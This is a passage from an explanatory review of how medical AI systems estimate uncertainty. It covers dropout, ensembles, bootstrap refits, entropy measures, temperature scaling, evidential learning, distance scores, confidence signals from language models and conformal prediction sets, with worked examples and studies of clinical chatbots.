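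They also varied the share of units switched off from 20% to 60%. A higher share generally produced more uncertainty for the same patients and scans, so the size of the estimate depends partly on a setting that the developers choose. Mosquera Rojas and colleagues checked the settings against the patients' actual diagnoses and found the lowest calibration error at 20% or 25%, depending on the prediction. Without such a check, a hospital cannot assume that the same uncertainty score means the same thing in two products.

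The runs in Monte Carlo dropout all come from one trained network, so they can share its mistakes. Korreman and Ren (2025) warn in *Understanding and leveraging uncertainties in autosegmentation for radiotherapy* that the method can fail to flag unfamiliar cases, particularly when they differ only subtly from the training data. For example, a small change in scanner settings might reduce accuracy without much changing the spread between runs.

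### Deep ensembles

To build a deep ensemble, developers train the same type of network several times. Each run starts from different random weights and usually goes through the data in a different order, so it produces a different network. The developers then apply all the networks to a new patient, average the predictions and measure how much they differ. Five to ten networks are usually enough. Mosquera Rojas and colleagues trained five for their glioma study, changing only the random seed.

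Most of the extra work falls to the developers, who have to train and store every network. An ensemble of five networks needs five runs per patient, compared with the 30 that Mosquera Rojas and colleagues chose for dropout. This makes ensembles practical for imaging software that many hospitals share. They are less suitable where each user needs a separately trained model, as with some devices controlled by brain signals. The early-exit ensemble, a variant that needs less computation, adds outputs at different depths of one network and compares them.

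De Jong and colleagues consider deep ensembles the state of the art for estimating epistemic uncertainty. They recommend adjusting the ensemble's probabilities afterwards to improve calibration. They add that an ordinary network's probabilities are often good estimates of uncertainty, so developers should test whether an ensemble improves on them. Few of the papers they reviewed made this comparison.

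The networks in an ensemble can all make the same mistake, so their agreement does not prove a prediction correct, although disagreement is still a reason to doubt it. If radiologists at the training hospital consistently missed one kind of small tumour, all five networks would learn from the same incomplete labels and might all predict with high confidence that a scan showing such a tumour was clear.

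Using larger networks may also make an ensemble's uncertainty estimates less reliable. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) describes "epistemic collapse", in which the estimate of epistemic uncertainty vanishes as networks grow. Developers who switch to an ensemble of larger networks should therefore not take a fall in disagreement as proof that epistemic uncertainty has fallen.

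Deep ensembles do not work for ordinary regression. Fitting a standard logistic regression to the same patients gives the same equation every time, whatever the starting values. Five fits would agree even if they all used the same 50 patients. Ensembles of regression models therefore need another source of variation.

### Refitting ordinary risk models

The bootstrap produces different models by varying which patients' records they are trained on. A developer with records from 500 people draws 500 records at random, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some people appear several times in the new sample and others not at all. The developer repeats the whole modelling process, including any selection of predictors, on this sample and on hundreds or thousands of others drawn the same way. Each resulting model then estimates the new patient's risk. The range containing the middle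 95% of these estimates is the uncertainty interval.

Riley and colleagues used 10,000 such refits to obtain the interval of about 8% to 58% for their heart attack patient. The original model used only eight candidate predictors and a technique that guards against fitting noise. Even so, a model trained on an equally reasonable sample of 500 people could have put this patient in a low-risk or a very high-risk group. Riley and colleagues also simulated training samples of 50 to 5,000 people. With the smaller samples, the estimates for one person often ranged from 0 to 100%.

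The bootstrap works with any type of model. It is practical for most regression equations but can take a lot of computing with large datasets, deep learning or repeated imputation of missing values. For a standard regression, developers can avoid refitting the model by calculating the interval from the estimated errors in the coefficients and how those errors vary together.

A hospital usually cannot run the bootstrap itself because most developers release only a single equation or an online calculator, which gives one risk estimate per patient. To reproduce the intervals, the hospital would need the refitted models, the table of errors or the original data. Riley and colleagues want developers to provide this information routinely. Without it, the software cannot produce an interval if clinicians later ask for one.

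The interval also leaves out uncertainty from anything that stays the same between refits. If the original model is poorly calibrated, the interval describes the spread of poorly calibrated predictions. Every refit uses patients from the same hospital, measured in the same way. Barreñada and colleagues also varied such choices in their study of ovarian tumours. Across 594 combinations, one patient's estimates spanned 99 percentage points, even with 10,000 training patients.

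Clinicians could help researchers decide what to vary besides the sample. A gynaecologist knows which tumour measurement methods are in use and how often a blood test is missing, and could say which of the 594 combinations are plausible in practice.

### The methods researchers use most

Monte Carlo dropout was the most common method in the healthcare reviews that counted how often each method was used. It ranked first in the 2022 review *Uncertainty-aware deep learning in healthcare*. Mosquera Rojas and colleagues cite a 2024 review by Lambert and colleagues of 218 papers on medical image analysis, where it also ranked first, followed by deep ensembles.

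In their 2026 review of 53 biosignal papers from before 2024, de Jong and colleagues found Monte Carlo dropout in 20 papers, ensembles in eight, variational inference in six and Gaussian processes in three. Some papers used more than one method.

Lechuga López and colleagues, whose 2025 survey covers healthcare more broadly, also describe Monte Carlo dropout as widely used in imaging and predictive modelling. None of the counts includes work from 2025 or 2026, so the order may have changed. The counts also cover research papers, not products used in hospitals. Dropout probably leads in large part because a team can often add it to a finished network without retraining.

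### Measuring the disagreement

To compare patients, researchers need to turn a set of predictions into a number. One common choice is entropy, which measures in bits how undecided a probability is. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, the formula is:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

A risk of 50% has an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum. A risk of 10% has 0.47 bits, a risk of 5% has 0.29, and a risk of 0% or 100% has none. The formula is symmetrical, so 95% has the same entropy as 5%.

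For N models with predictions p₁ to p_N and an average prediction p̄, researchers calculate three quantities:

Total entropy = H(p̄)

Mean entropy within models = [H(p₁) + … + H(p_N)] ÷ N

Mutual information = total entropy − mean entropy within models

The mutual information is high when individual models make confident predictions that contradict one another. For patient B, the five entropies are 0.29, 0.29, 0.47, 0.47 and 1 bit, with a mean of about 0.50. The total uncertainty is 1 bit because the average risk is 50%. Subtracting the mean entropy leaves about 0.50 bits for disagreement between the models.

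| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Five estimated risks | 50, 48, 52, 49, 51% | 5, 95, 10, 90, 50% |
| Average risk | 50% | 50% |
| Total entropy | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Mean entropy within models | 0.999 bits | 0.50 bits |
| Mutual information | 0.001 bits | 0.50 bits |

With more than two possible diagnoses, the entropy formula sums −p log₂ p over all of them, and the other steps stay the same.

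Few clinicians are used to measuring uncertainty in bits, and De Jong and colleagues believe that the average probability and the variance between models are easier for them to interpret. The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, is about 1 percentage point for patient A and 38 percentage points for patient B.

The variance of the models' predictions can be small because the models agree or because the predicted risks are close to 0 or 100%. A network first calculates a score that can be any number, then converts it into a probability between 0 and 100%. Two models with scores of −1 and 1 give risks of 27% and 73%, while two with scores of −5 and −3 give 0.7% and 4.7%. The scores differ by 2 in both pairs, but the risks differ by 46 percentage points in the first pair and 4 in the second. De Jong and colleagues suggest calculating the variance of the scores instead, but clinicians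 would find that harder to interpret.

### Whether the two kinds of uncertainty call for different actions

Researchers commonly treat the entropy within models as aleatoric uncertainty and the mutual information as epistemic uncertainty. If they are right, the software could suggest what to do next. Patient A would need new information, such as another test, because the models all give similarly uncertain predictions from the current data. Patient B might benefit from a specialist's opinion, because someone better at interpreting the same data could perhaps settle the case.

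*Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* argues that clinicians should act on this distinction. They would respond to aleatoric uncertainty by managing the risk and accepting that biology varies, and to epistemic uncertainty by collecting more data, consulting an expert or avoiding an automated decision. The article also warns that low-confidence areas marked on medical images often reflect gaps in the model's training, and that clinicians may mistake them for medically difficult areas. It is a perspective article and does not test whether patients do better when clinicians follow this approach.

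Two other papers from 2026 support the aim but do not prescribe clinical actions. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* argues that users of medical imaging models must understand why a model is uncertain. Wizgall and colleagues consider the reason for the uncertainty as important as its amount.

However, de Jong and colleagues say in their biosignal review that it is not feasible to base different actions on current uncertainty estimates in classification, where a model chooses between categories such as "disease" and "no disease".

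The formulas cause part of the problem. The total uncertainty for a yes-or-no prediction cannot exceed 1 bit, and the two parts must add up to the total. Suppose all five models return 50% for an ECG from an unfamiliar machine. The entropy within models is then 1 bit, so the disagreement term must be zero and the uncertainty appears entirely aleatoric. A doctor following the rule would order another recording, although a cardiologist might have read the first one easily.

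De Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024) tested the separation directly in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* by changing one kind of uncertainty at a time. They first trained models on between 1% and 100% of a dataset. More data should lower the epistemic estimate and leave the aleatoric estimate unchanged, but the aleatoric estimate usually rose. They then randomized a growing share of the training labels, which should raise only the aleatoric estimate. One approach, in which the network predicts the noise as a separate output, raised both estimates, while the entropy formulas kept the epistemic estimate fairly steady.

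Deep ensembles combined with the entropy formulas did best, but no method fully separated epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. The main experiments used photographs, pictures of clothing, chemical measurements of wine and brain recordings, so most of the data were not medical. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, an ensemble isolated epistemic uncertainty, but its aleatoric estimate still responded to both kinds. This suggests that the epistemic estimate, which measures disagreement between models, may be more trustworthy than the aleatoric one.

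Critics of the split also note that the two estimates tend to rise and fall together. *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025), a study of pulse signals, advises caution for this reason. Some correlation is unavoidable, because very noisy recordings are often also rare in the training data. De Jong and colleagues therefore argue that correlation alone does not prove that a method has failed. But *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) compared the estimates with a measure of the true aleatoric uncertainty on ImageNet and found that the two estimates correlated with each other considerably more than was unavoidable.

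Wizgall and colleagues report more favourable results for predictions on a continuous scale. They took real measurements from 13 datasets and simulated the outcomes, which let them calculate both kinds of uncertainty exactly. They compared the estimates from 17 methods with the true values, using a scale on which 1 means a perfect ranking. The methods scored between 0.16 and 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty and between 0.42 and 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty.

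The two estimates from a deep ensemble were no more closely linked than the true quantities when epistemic uncertainty was defined as only the spread of plausible answers, but somewhat too closely linked when the definition also included the model's systematic error. Part of the dispute is therefore about definitions. The study did not include classification, so its results do not resolve de Jong and colleagues' objection to using the split for diagnoses.

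Hospital data make the separation even harder, because one fault can cause both kinds of uncertainty. *Evaluation of Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Software Ensembles for Hippocampal Segmentation* (2026) examines programs that outline the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory. A poor-quality scan contains less information, which raises aleatoric uncertainty. It may also look different from the training scans, which makes the programs disagree. It is then unclear which kind of uncertainty the disagreement reflects.

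Splitting the total uncertainty into two parts also does not clearly help to find errors. In the glioma study, Mosquera Rojas and colleagues found that the two parts, used separately, did not consistently identify wrong predictions better than the total. Korreman and Ren suggest that a single combined measure may be more practical for clinicians who check outlines for radiotherapy.

For diagnosis, hospitals should not yet use the split to decide whether a patient needs another test or opinion. They can use the total uncertainty to pick out cases to review, and check directly for likely causes, such as a missing blood result, a detached lead or an unfamiliar scanner. The intensive care clinicians Harrigan and colleagues interviewed wanted to know about such causes. Developers who still hope to use the split could ask specialists to sort uncertain cases into those they can resolve from the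 existing data and those that need a new test, then check whether the two estimates distinguish between the groups.

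## Estimating uncertainty from a single model, including language models

Deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout both require extra computation. Many hospitals cannot use either method because they bought their software as a finished product and cannot retrain the network or switch off its units. A doctor who types a question into a chatbot has even less access and sees only the text of the reply.

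Methods that use a single model avoid most of the extra computation that several models require, and a few need only the model's output. But without other models to compare, these methods need a different way to detect unfamiliar patients, and several don't include one.

### Softmax probabilities and temperature scaling

A network that chooses between diagnoses first calculates a score for each. The softmax formula converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 100%:

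p_c = exp(z_c) ÷ [exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)]

Here z_c is the score for diagnosis c, and K is the number of possible diagnoses. Suppose a network reads a chest X-ray and gives pneumonia a score of 3, heart failure a score of 1 and "neither" a score of 0. The exponentials are 20.1, 2.7 and 1, which sum to 23.8, so the probability of pneumonia is 20.1 ÷ 23.8, or 84%.

De Jong and colleagues point out that these probabilities already express aleatoric uncertainty. The probabilities leave out epistemic uncertainty, so they are too confident when the network has learned too little. They can also be too confident for patients similar to those in the training data. Training keeps pushing the probability of the right diagnosis toward 100%, even once the network ranks that diagnosis first for every training patient. As a result, the network's scores keep growing, and its probabilities for new patients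 become more extreme than its accuracy justifies.

Temperature scaling corrects this by dividing every score by the same number, the temperature T, before applying softmax:

p_c = exp(z_c ÷ T) ÷ [exp(z₁ ÷ T) + … + exp(z_K ÷ T)]

A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even. With T = 2, the probability of pneumonia falls from 84% to 63%.

| | Pneumonia | Heart failure | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
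| Score | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Probability at T = 1 | 84% | 11% | 4% |
| Probability at T = 2 | 63% | 23% | 14% |

Developers choose the temperature T using patients they kept out of training. For each patient they calculate a penalty, −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the true diagnosis, and they pick the T with the lowest average penalty. If the patient in the table has pneumonia, the penalty is 0.17 at T = 1 and 0.46 at T = 2. If the patient has heart failure, it is 2.17 at T = 1 and 1.46 at T = 2. The higher temperature has the lower average penalty when the network gives high probabilities to wrong diagnoses often enough.

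Dividing all the scores by one number does not change their order, so the network makes the same mistakes with less confidence. The correction also does not depend on the patient. If the developers trained the network on adults and a hospital uses it on a child, T = 2 lowers an 84% probability to 63%, as it would for an adult.

A hospital can apply temperature scaling without access to the software's internals, provided the software shows the probability of every diagnosis. The method raises each probability to the power 1 ÷ T, which means taking square roots when T = 2, and then rescales the results to add up to 100%. The hospital needs a set of its own patients with confirmed diagnoses, and clinicians would have to say which patients resemble the ones the software will be used on. Temperature scaling takes very little computing, but only three of the 53 biosignal papers that de Jong and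 colleagues reviewed recalibrated probabilities after training.

Softmax does not apply to outcomes on a continuous scale, such as blood pressure. For these, a network can have two outputs, a best estimate μ and a variance σ² that describes how far the estimate is likely to be wrong. If y is the true value, the training penalty is:

½ ln σ² + (y − μ)² ÷ (2σ²)

Suppose the estimate is wrong by 10 mmHg. The penalty is 3.61 if the network gave a standard deviation σ of 5, 2.80 if it gave 10, and 3.12 if it gave 20. The average penalty is lowest when σ matches the network's typical error for similar patients. This σ too measures only aleatoric uncertainty, and the formula does not require it to be larger for a patient unlike any in the training data.

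### Repeating the prediction on altered inputs

Test-time augmentation runs one network on slightly altered copies of an input. Software that assesses photographs of skin might rotate the picture by a few degrees, crop it and brighten it, then predict from each copy. As with dropout, the average becomes the prediction and the spread measures the uncertainty. If the probability of melanoma stays between 80% and 84%, it barely depends on how the photograph was taken. If it ranges from 30% to 90%, the result depends on details that have nothing to do with the patient, and a new photograph may help.

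The method needs no retraining and works with closed software that accepts edited files, although 20 copies take 20 times as long as one.

The alterations must leave the diagnosis unchanged, and clinicians can judge better than engineers which ones do. Mirroring a photograph of a mole is harmless, but mirroring a chest X-ray puts the heart on the wrong side, which in a real patient would mean a rare anatomical condition. Stretching an ECG trace vertically raises the voltages that cardiologists use to recognise thickened heart muscle.

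For a risk model that uses blood tests, developers can vary each result within the laboratory's measurement error. If the predicted risk of sepsis rises from 31% to 45% after a change in lactate within that error, the doctor has a reason to repeat the test.

A prediction can stay the same across altered copies of an image and still be wrong. If the training photographs included few patients with dark skin, rotating and brightening a new photograph of dark skin will not reveal that shortage, because every copy shows the same unfamiliar skin.

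### Evidential deep learning

In evidential deep learning, one network estimates how much evidence it has found for each diagnosis. The output for diagnosis k is an amount of evidence e_k, which can be zero or any positive number. In the usual version, the remaining quantities follow from it:

α_k = e_k + 1

S = α₁ + … + α_K

Probability of diagnosis k = α_k ÷ S

Vacuity = K ÷ S

The α values define a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how plausible each possible set of probabilities is. The more evidence there is, the more tightly the distribution clusters around one set. Vacuity measures the lack of evidence. It is 1 when there is no evidence and approaches 0 as evidence accumulates.

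| | Much evidence | Little evidence | Conflicting evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence for pneumonia, heart failure, neither | 40, 5, 2 | 1, 0, 0 | 22, 22, 3 |
| α values | 41, 6, 3 | 2, 1, 1 | 23, 23, 4 |
| S | 50 | 4 | 50 |
| Probability of pneumonia | 82% | 50% | 46% |
| Standard deviation of that probability | 5 points | 22 points | 7 points |
| Vacuity | 0.06 | 0.75 | 0.06 |

Two of these patients have a probability of pneumonia close to 50%, for different reasons. In one case, the model has little evidence (vacuity). The image may be unlike anything in the training data, but a radiologist might still read it easily. In the other, the evidence conflicts (dissonance), and the doctor could order a test that separates pneumonia from heart failure. De Jong and colleagues suggest that clinicians may find vacuity and dissonance easier to interpret than the aleatoric and epistemic labels,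 but few researchers working on biosignals have explored this.

Evidential networks take about as long to train and run as ordinary ones, which helps explain their popularity. Lechuga López and colleagues report wide use across healthcare, including prostate cancer grading and eye imaging. For biosignals, de Jong and colleagues report that evidential networks gave better uncertainty estimates than standard networks when classifying hand grasps from muscle recordings, and that in a study of heart attack detection the uncertainty rose with the noise in the ECG. The biosignal studies generally did not compare the method with ensembles or dropout, so they cannot show whether it is a good substitute for either.

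The main criticism is that a training label records that a patient had pneumonia, for example, but not how much evidence the X-ray contained. The network has to learn evidence values indirectly, and they depend partly on the penalty that developers choose for assigning too much evidence. A value of 40 does not mean that the training data included 40 similar patients. The network can assign a lot of evidence to an unfamiliar image and so appear confident when it should not. De Jong and colleagues write that the method has detected out-of-distribution cases well but does not represent epistemic uncertainty faithfully.

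### Distance from the training patients

A more direct way to detect an unfamiliar patient is to measure how far the patient's data lie from the training patients' data. Van Daalen, Sasidharan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Uncertainty Quantification for Oncology*, describe a model whose uncertainty estimate began with a question from radiologists at their hospital. The radiologists wanted software to sort thymic epithelial tumours, which grow in a gland behind the breastbone, into low and high risk from CT scans. The disease is rare, and ten years of records had yielded few patients. The radiologists asked how sure they could be of a prediction for a new patient if nobody could enlarge the dataset.

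The model is a logistic regression trained on 100 patients and tested on another 32, with an accuracy of 75%. It uses two features of the tumour on the scan, how round it is and how bright its brightest parts are, so each patient can be plotted as a point on a two-dimensional chart. The team measured the distance between two patients by adding their difference in roundness to their difference in brightness.

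For each new patient, they found the nearest low-risk and the nearest high-risk patient in the training data. The uncertainty score for a risk class is:

Uncertainty = (distance to nearest patient in the class)² ÷ distance to nearest patient outside it

A score near 0 means the patient is close to a member of the class and comparatively far from everyone else. The team then assigned the patient to the class with the lower score. They give three examples, all of which the regression had classified as high risk.

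| Regression's probability of high risk | Distance to nearest low-risk patient | Distance to nearest high-risk patient | Class chosen by distance | Class found by pathology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48% | 0.19 | 0.28 | Low | Low |
| 70% | 0.19 | 0.34 | Low | High |
| 98% | 3.83 | 0.51 | High | Low |

Using the distance score corrected one mistake, introduced another and left a third uncorrected. Choosing the class with the lower score turned the uncertainty estimate into a second classifier that assigns each patient the diagnosis of the most similar training patient. For the patients at 48% and 70%, it would have been safer to report that the two methods disagreed and leave the decision to the radiologist.

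The formula gave the patient at 98% a misleadingly low uncertainty score. This patient's tumour was far from every training patient, but much further from the low-risk ones than the high-risk ones, and dividing by 3.83 shrank the score to 0.07. The plain distance of 0.51 would have been a better warning, because three quarters of the distances within the high-risk training group were 0.38 or less. Van Daalen and colleagues acknowledge that their score can miss such outliers. They suggest comparing each patient with several neighbours instead of one, or giving more weight to empty regions of the chart.

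They also propose showing clinicians a traffic light instead of a number. In their worked example, the light is green if the patient's distance is below the median distance in the training data, amber if it is between the median and the 75th percentile, and red above that. The patient was a 67-year-old man whose scan for prostate cancer had revealed an unexpected lump in his chest. The model gave the lump a 10% probability of being high risk. The nearest low-risk patient was 0.21 away, just above the median of 0.20, so the light was amber. His doctors went ahead with his prostate cancer treatment and decided to watch the lump, taking his age into account. The example cannot show whether the light helped, because there was no tissue diagnosis of the lump and no comparison with doctors who did not see the light.

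Half of the training distances lie above the median, so these thresholds would turn the light amber or red for many ordinary patients. Van Daalen and colleagues do not recommend them for general use and want each clinic to set its own thresholds for each model, taking into account disease guidelines and the consequences of a wrong diagnosis. They fear that a universal number would become a "magic cutoff", like the fixed brightness value that doctors use to separate benign from malignant lesions on some scans.

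Distance from the training data reflects only the features that the software measures. A tumour that had shrunk after earlier treatment might have an ordinary shape and brightness, so its distance would be small even though no training patient had received that treatment. A small distance also does not settle the diagnosis where the features of low-risk and high-risk patients overlap.

With many features, even a large dataset has no patients with most combinations of values, and the distances become harder to interpret. Density methods instead learn which combinations are common and flag a patient whose combination is rare. But a rare combination can belong to an easy case, such as a very large and obvious tumour. Clinicians could review a sample of flagged patients and say which cases were difficult.

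### Confidence signals from language models

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it uses the softmax formula to give every token in its vocabulary a probability, and usually picks one at random in proportion to these probabilities. In a multiple-choice question, the probability of the token "B" can serve as the model's confidence in answer B.

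Uncertainty is harder to estimate for free text. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so a long answer can have a low probability even if every token was likely. Twenty tokens with a probability of 95% each have a joint probability of only 36%. Developers can average over the tokens to correct for length, but the probabilities also depend on wording. A model might divide its probability between "pulmonary embolism" and "a blood clot in the lung", and neither phrase's probability would then reflect the total for that diagnosis.

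Another difficulty is that many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. Once the reasoning reaches a diagnosis, the token that names it may have a probability close to 100%, even if the earlier steps were very uncertain. A doctor using a chat window cannot see token probabilities anyway, although some companies provide them to programmers for some models.

A doctor can prompt a language model for a confidence level, but the model generates "90% sure" in the same way as the rest of its answer, so nothing guarantees that nine out of ten such answers are correct. Maximin Lange, a researcher at King's College London, gives an example in Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026). In testing, Lange and colleagues saw models make fluent recommendations for patients outside the conditions the models had been validated for, with the same numeric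 confidence as for a textbook case. The article does not report how often this happened.

Without a numerical estimate of uncertainty, a doctor can judge a language model's confidence only from its wording. Hunton, The and Ilgen (2026) warn in *The arc of uncertainty across clinicians’ interactions with AI* that language models usually phrase their answers with great confidence even when their internal certainty is low. A model may also cite appropriate sources without mentioning the other diagnoses it considered.

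Wording can also overstate the medical evidence. Guideline panels grade how strongly they recommend a treatment and, separately, how good the evidence for it is. They call a recommendation weak when the right choice depends on the patient's circumstances or wishes. *Risk of Guideline Overselling and Certainty Inflation in GPT-5 Responses* (2026) warns that a language model may turn such a recommendation into definite advice. The answer would then report the recommended treatment correctly but overstate how strongly the guideline recommends it, and a confidence score for the whole answer would not separate the correct part from the error.

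### Agreement between repeated answers

A language model can give different answers to the same question, which Hunton and colleagues list among the features that distinguish language models from older decision aids. Users can estimate the model's uncertainty by asking the question several times and counting how often the answers agree. Each attempt needs a new session because earlier answers in a conversation influence later ones.

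How much the answers vary depends on a temperature setting, which works like the T in temperature scaling. At a temperature close to zero, the model nearly always picks the most probable token, so ten identical answers provide little information about its uncertainty. Users of a chat service usually cannot see or change the setting.

Semantic entropy groups a language model's answers by meaning before measuring how much they vary, so different phrases for the same diagnosis count as one answer. Suppose a doctor asks a model ten times for the most likely cause of a patient's sudden breathlessness. Four replies are "pulmonary embolism", three are "a clot in the lungs", one is "PE" and two are "pneumonia". Counting the four phrases as separate answers gives an entropy of 1.85 bits. Grouping the three names for a lung clot makes the shares 80% and 20%, and the entropy falls to 0.72 bits. Ten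 replies divided equally among five different diagnoses would give 2.32 bits.

Software usually groups the answers using another language model, which checks whether each answer implies the other. In medicine, whether two answers mean the same thing depends on the decision being made. "Bacterial pneumonia" and "viral pneumonia" may belong in one group when a doctor is deciding whether to admit the patient, but not when deciding whether to give antibiotics. Clinicians need to set the rules for grouping, since an engineer could reduce the measured uncertainty just by making the groups broader.

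| Signal | What it requires | Available from text alone |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Access to the model, or a service that returns them | No |
| Stated confidence | One reply | Yes |
| Agreement between answers | Several replies from separate sessions | Yes |
| Semantic entropy | Several replies and a rule for grouping them | Yes, by counting the replies in each group |

A doctor can also reword the question between attempts, much as test-time augmentation alters an image. This may reveal more than repeating the question exactly, because the answer depends on how a clinician frames the problem. If the diagnosis changes when the doctor mentions the rash before the fever, the doctor should not rely on either diagnosis.

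Asking a model the same question several times is useful even when there is no correct answer to compare with. In a 2025 study reported by Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, Landon, Savage and colleagues tested how language models' advice varies in difficult hospital decisions. They put four dilemmas to six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in five separate sessions each. One dilemma was whether to transfuse a patient with borderline haemoglobin. A doctor who sees a model's advice change between sessions learns that the recommendation depends partly on chance, but still has to make the judgement when the advice stays the same.

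### Consistency and correctness in medical answers

Disagreement among a model's answers is a useful warning only if its wrong answers vary more than its right ones. A model that has learned something false can repeat it every time. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) gives an example from mental health care, using 19 case descriptions and four types of intervention. Models recommended treatments and separately rated the available options, scoring poor initial choices below zero. Other models rated 15% of the recommendations from Qwen3-8B, a small model, below zero, but Qwen3-8B itself rated only 4% that low. Checking the model against its own ratings would have missed most of the recommendations that other models rated as poor.

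The same study included newer models such as Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. Across 29 models, between 3% and 14% of each model's recommendations were options that the same model had rated below zero for that case. Claude Opus 5 had the highest share, but it also recommended a broader range of options and gave relatively low ratings, so its advice was not necessarily the worst. Models that listed more options per answer tended to contradict themselves more (rank correlation 0.38). Counting contradictions can therefore penalise a model for mentioning alternatives, which doctors often want. The ratings also came from language models, so they measure agreement between models rather than benefit to patients.

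An Israeli study published in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in October 2026 suggests that language models have trouble with the same questions as doctors. *Language models only rarely recommend unnecessary tests* (Blizovsky, 2026) reports that the researchers wrote 225 scenarios based on 15 recommendations by medical societies against unnecessary tests and treatments. Some scenarios called for no intervention, while matching ones added details that justified one. The researchers could therefore distinguish a model that recognised when an intervention was justified from one that advised against everything.

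*AI chatbots can identify unnecessary medical tests* (Swan, 2026) reports that the six models advised against unnecessary interventions in 94.6% of cases and wrongly advised against necessary ones in 0.6%. But they recommended an unnecessary ECG in 28.3% of responses about low-risk patients, and an unnecessary thyroid ultrasound in 42.8% of cases with a small nodule found by chance. The researchers connect these errors with hesitation among doctors, whose writing the models learned from.

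An average of 28.3% could mean that every model recommended the ECG some of the time or that a few models always did. Guy Laban, one of the researchers, warned that the rate of unnecessary recommendations on identical cases ranged from below 10% to 80% depending on the chatbot. A doctor who asks one chatbot ten times could get the same unnecessary recommendation most of the time, and asking a different chatbot might reveal the disagreement sooner.

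Doctors often express uncertainty by keeping a list of possible explanations, known as a differential diagnosis, and shortening it as results come in. In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) tested how well 21 language models do this. They revealed each of 29 published teaching cases in steps, asking for the possible diagnoses, the tests to order, the final diagnosis and the treatment. Each model worked through every case three times. The newest models included GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4.

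The models were best at the final diagnosis and worst at the differential diagnosis, where many models gave answers that were not fully correct more than 80% of the time. Rao and colleagues conclude that language models "collapse prematurely onto single answers" while clinicians preserve uncertainty. If they are right, a model's repeated answers could agree on one diagnosis, and so appear confident, while a careful doctor would still be considering several.

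The scoring does not fully support that conclusion. An answer counted as fully correct only if it included every correct diagnosis and no incorrect one. A model therefore failed whether it listed too many possibilities or named only one, and the failure rate does not show which error was more common. The gap was also smaller on the study's measure of accuracy for each question. By that measure, the models scored about 8 percentage points lower on the differential than on questions about tests, and 13 points higher on the final diagnosis. Rao and colleagues also switched off optional reasoning settings and did not compare the models with doctors.

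The experiment measured the models' accuracy but not their confidence, so it cannot show whether any confidence signal would have identified the wrong lists. Rao and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Griot and colleagues that addresses this question more directly, and whose title states that language models "lack essential metacognition for reliable medical reasoning". Metacognition here means recognising the limits of one's own knowledge. Companies have since released newer models, and a hospital cannot assume that a signal works equally well in all of them. A new version can be more accurate than the last while its stated confidence is less informative, for instance if it reports 95% confidence in every answer.

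Some researchers are trying to change how the model answers instead of scoring the answer afterwards. Lange and colleagues developed BODHI, a framework that makes a language model present several possible diagnoses and ask for the information it needs to choose between them. Managed Healthcare Executive reports that with BODHI, one model asked an appropriate clarifying question in 97% of cases, up from less than 8%, and another did so in about 74%, up from zero. So far the team has tested BODHI only on written cases, where the missing information is easy to supply. A doctor on a night shift may be unable to get it before morning and will still have to decide what to do.

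## Conformal prediction and its coverage guarantee

Conformal prediction turns an uncertainty score into a list of diagnoses, called a prediction set, that contains the true diagnosis at a rate chosen in advance, such as 90%. A doctor cannot convert the score alone, such as a vacuity of 0.06 or eight matching answers out of ten, into a known error rate. The method works with a regression, a single network or an ensemble, without retraining the model. The 2022 review *Uncertainty-aware deep learning in healthcare* found that it performed about as well as Monte Carlo dropout and was easy to interpret.

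### From scores to a set of diagnoses

In the usual version, split conformal prediction, developers keep some patients with confirmed diagnoses out of training. For each of these calibration patients, they score how badly the model did. A simple score is one minus the probability the model gave to the true diagnosis. For a patient who had pneumonia, the score is 0.30 if the model gave pneumonia a probability of 0.70, and 0.95 if it gave a probability of only 0.05.

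The developers then sort the scores from lowest to highest and take one of them as the threshold. With n calibration patients and an error rate of α, the threshold is the score in this position:

k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

With 99 calibration patients and an error rate of 10%, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. Suppose that score is 0.80. For a new patient, the software calculates the score each possible diagnosis would have if it were the true one, and keeps every diagnosis that scores 0.80 or less, which means a probability of at least 0.20.

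| Diagnosis | Probability | Score | In the set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.55 | 0.45 | Yes |
| Heart failure | 0.30 | 0.70 | Yes |
| Chronic lung disease | 0.10 | 0.90 | No |
| Pulmonary embolism | 0.05 | 0.95 | No |

This patient's set is pneumonia and heart failure. A patient with a probability of 0.95 for pneumonia would get a set containing only pneumonia. For a continuous outcome such as blood pressure, the score can be the size of the model's error. If the 90th smallest error is 12 mmHg, each new patient gets an interval from 12 mmHg below the prediction to 12 mmHg above it.

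With this simple score, a set can also be empty. If a model spreads its probability evenly over six diagnoses, each has about 0.17 and none reaches 0.20. A common alternative, called adaptive prediction sets, adds diagnoses to the set from most to least likely until their total probability reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 0.90, the set for the patient in the table would contain three diagnoses, because the first two add up to only 0.85.

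### Why the rate holds

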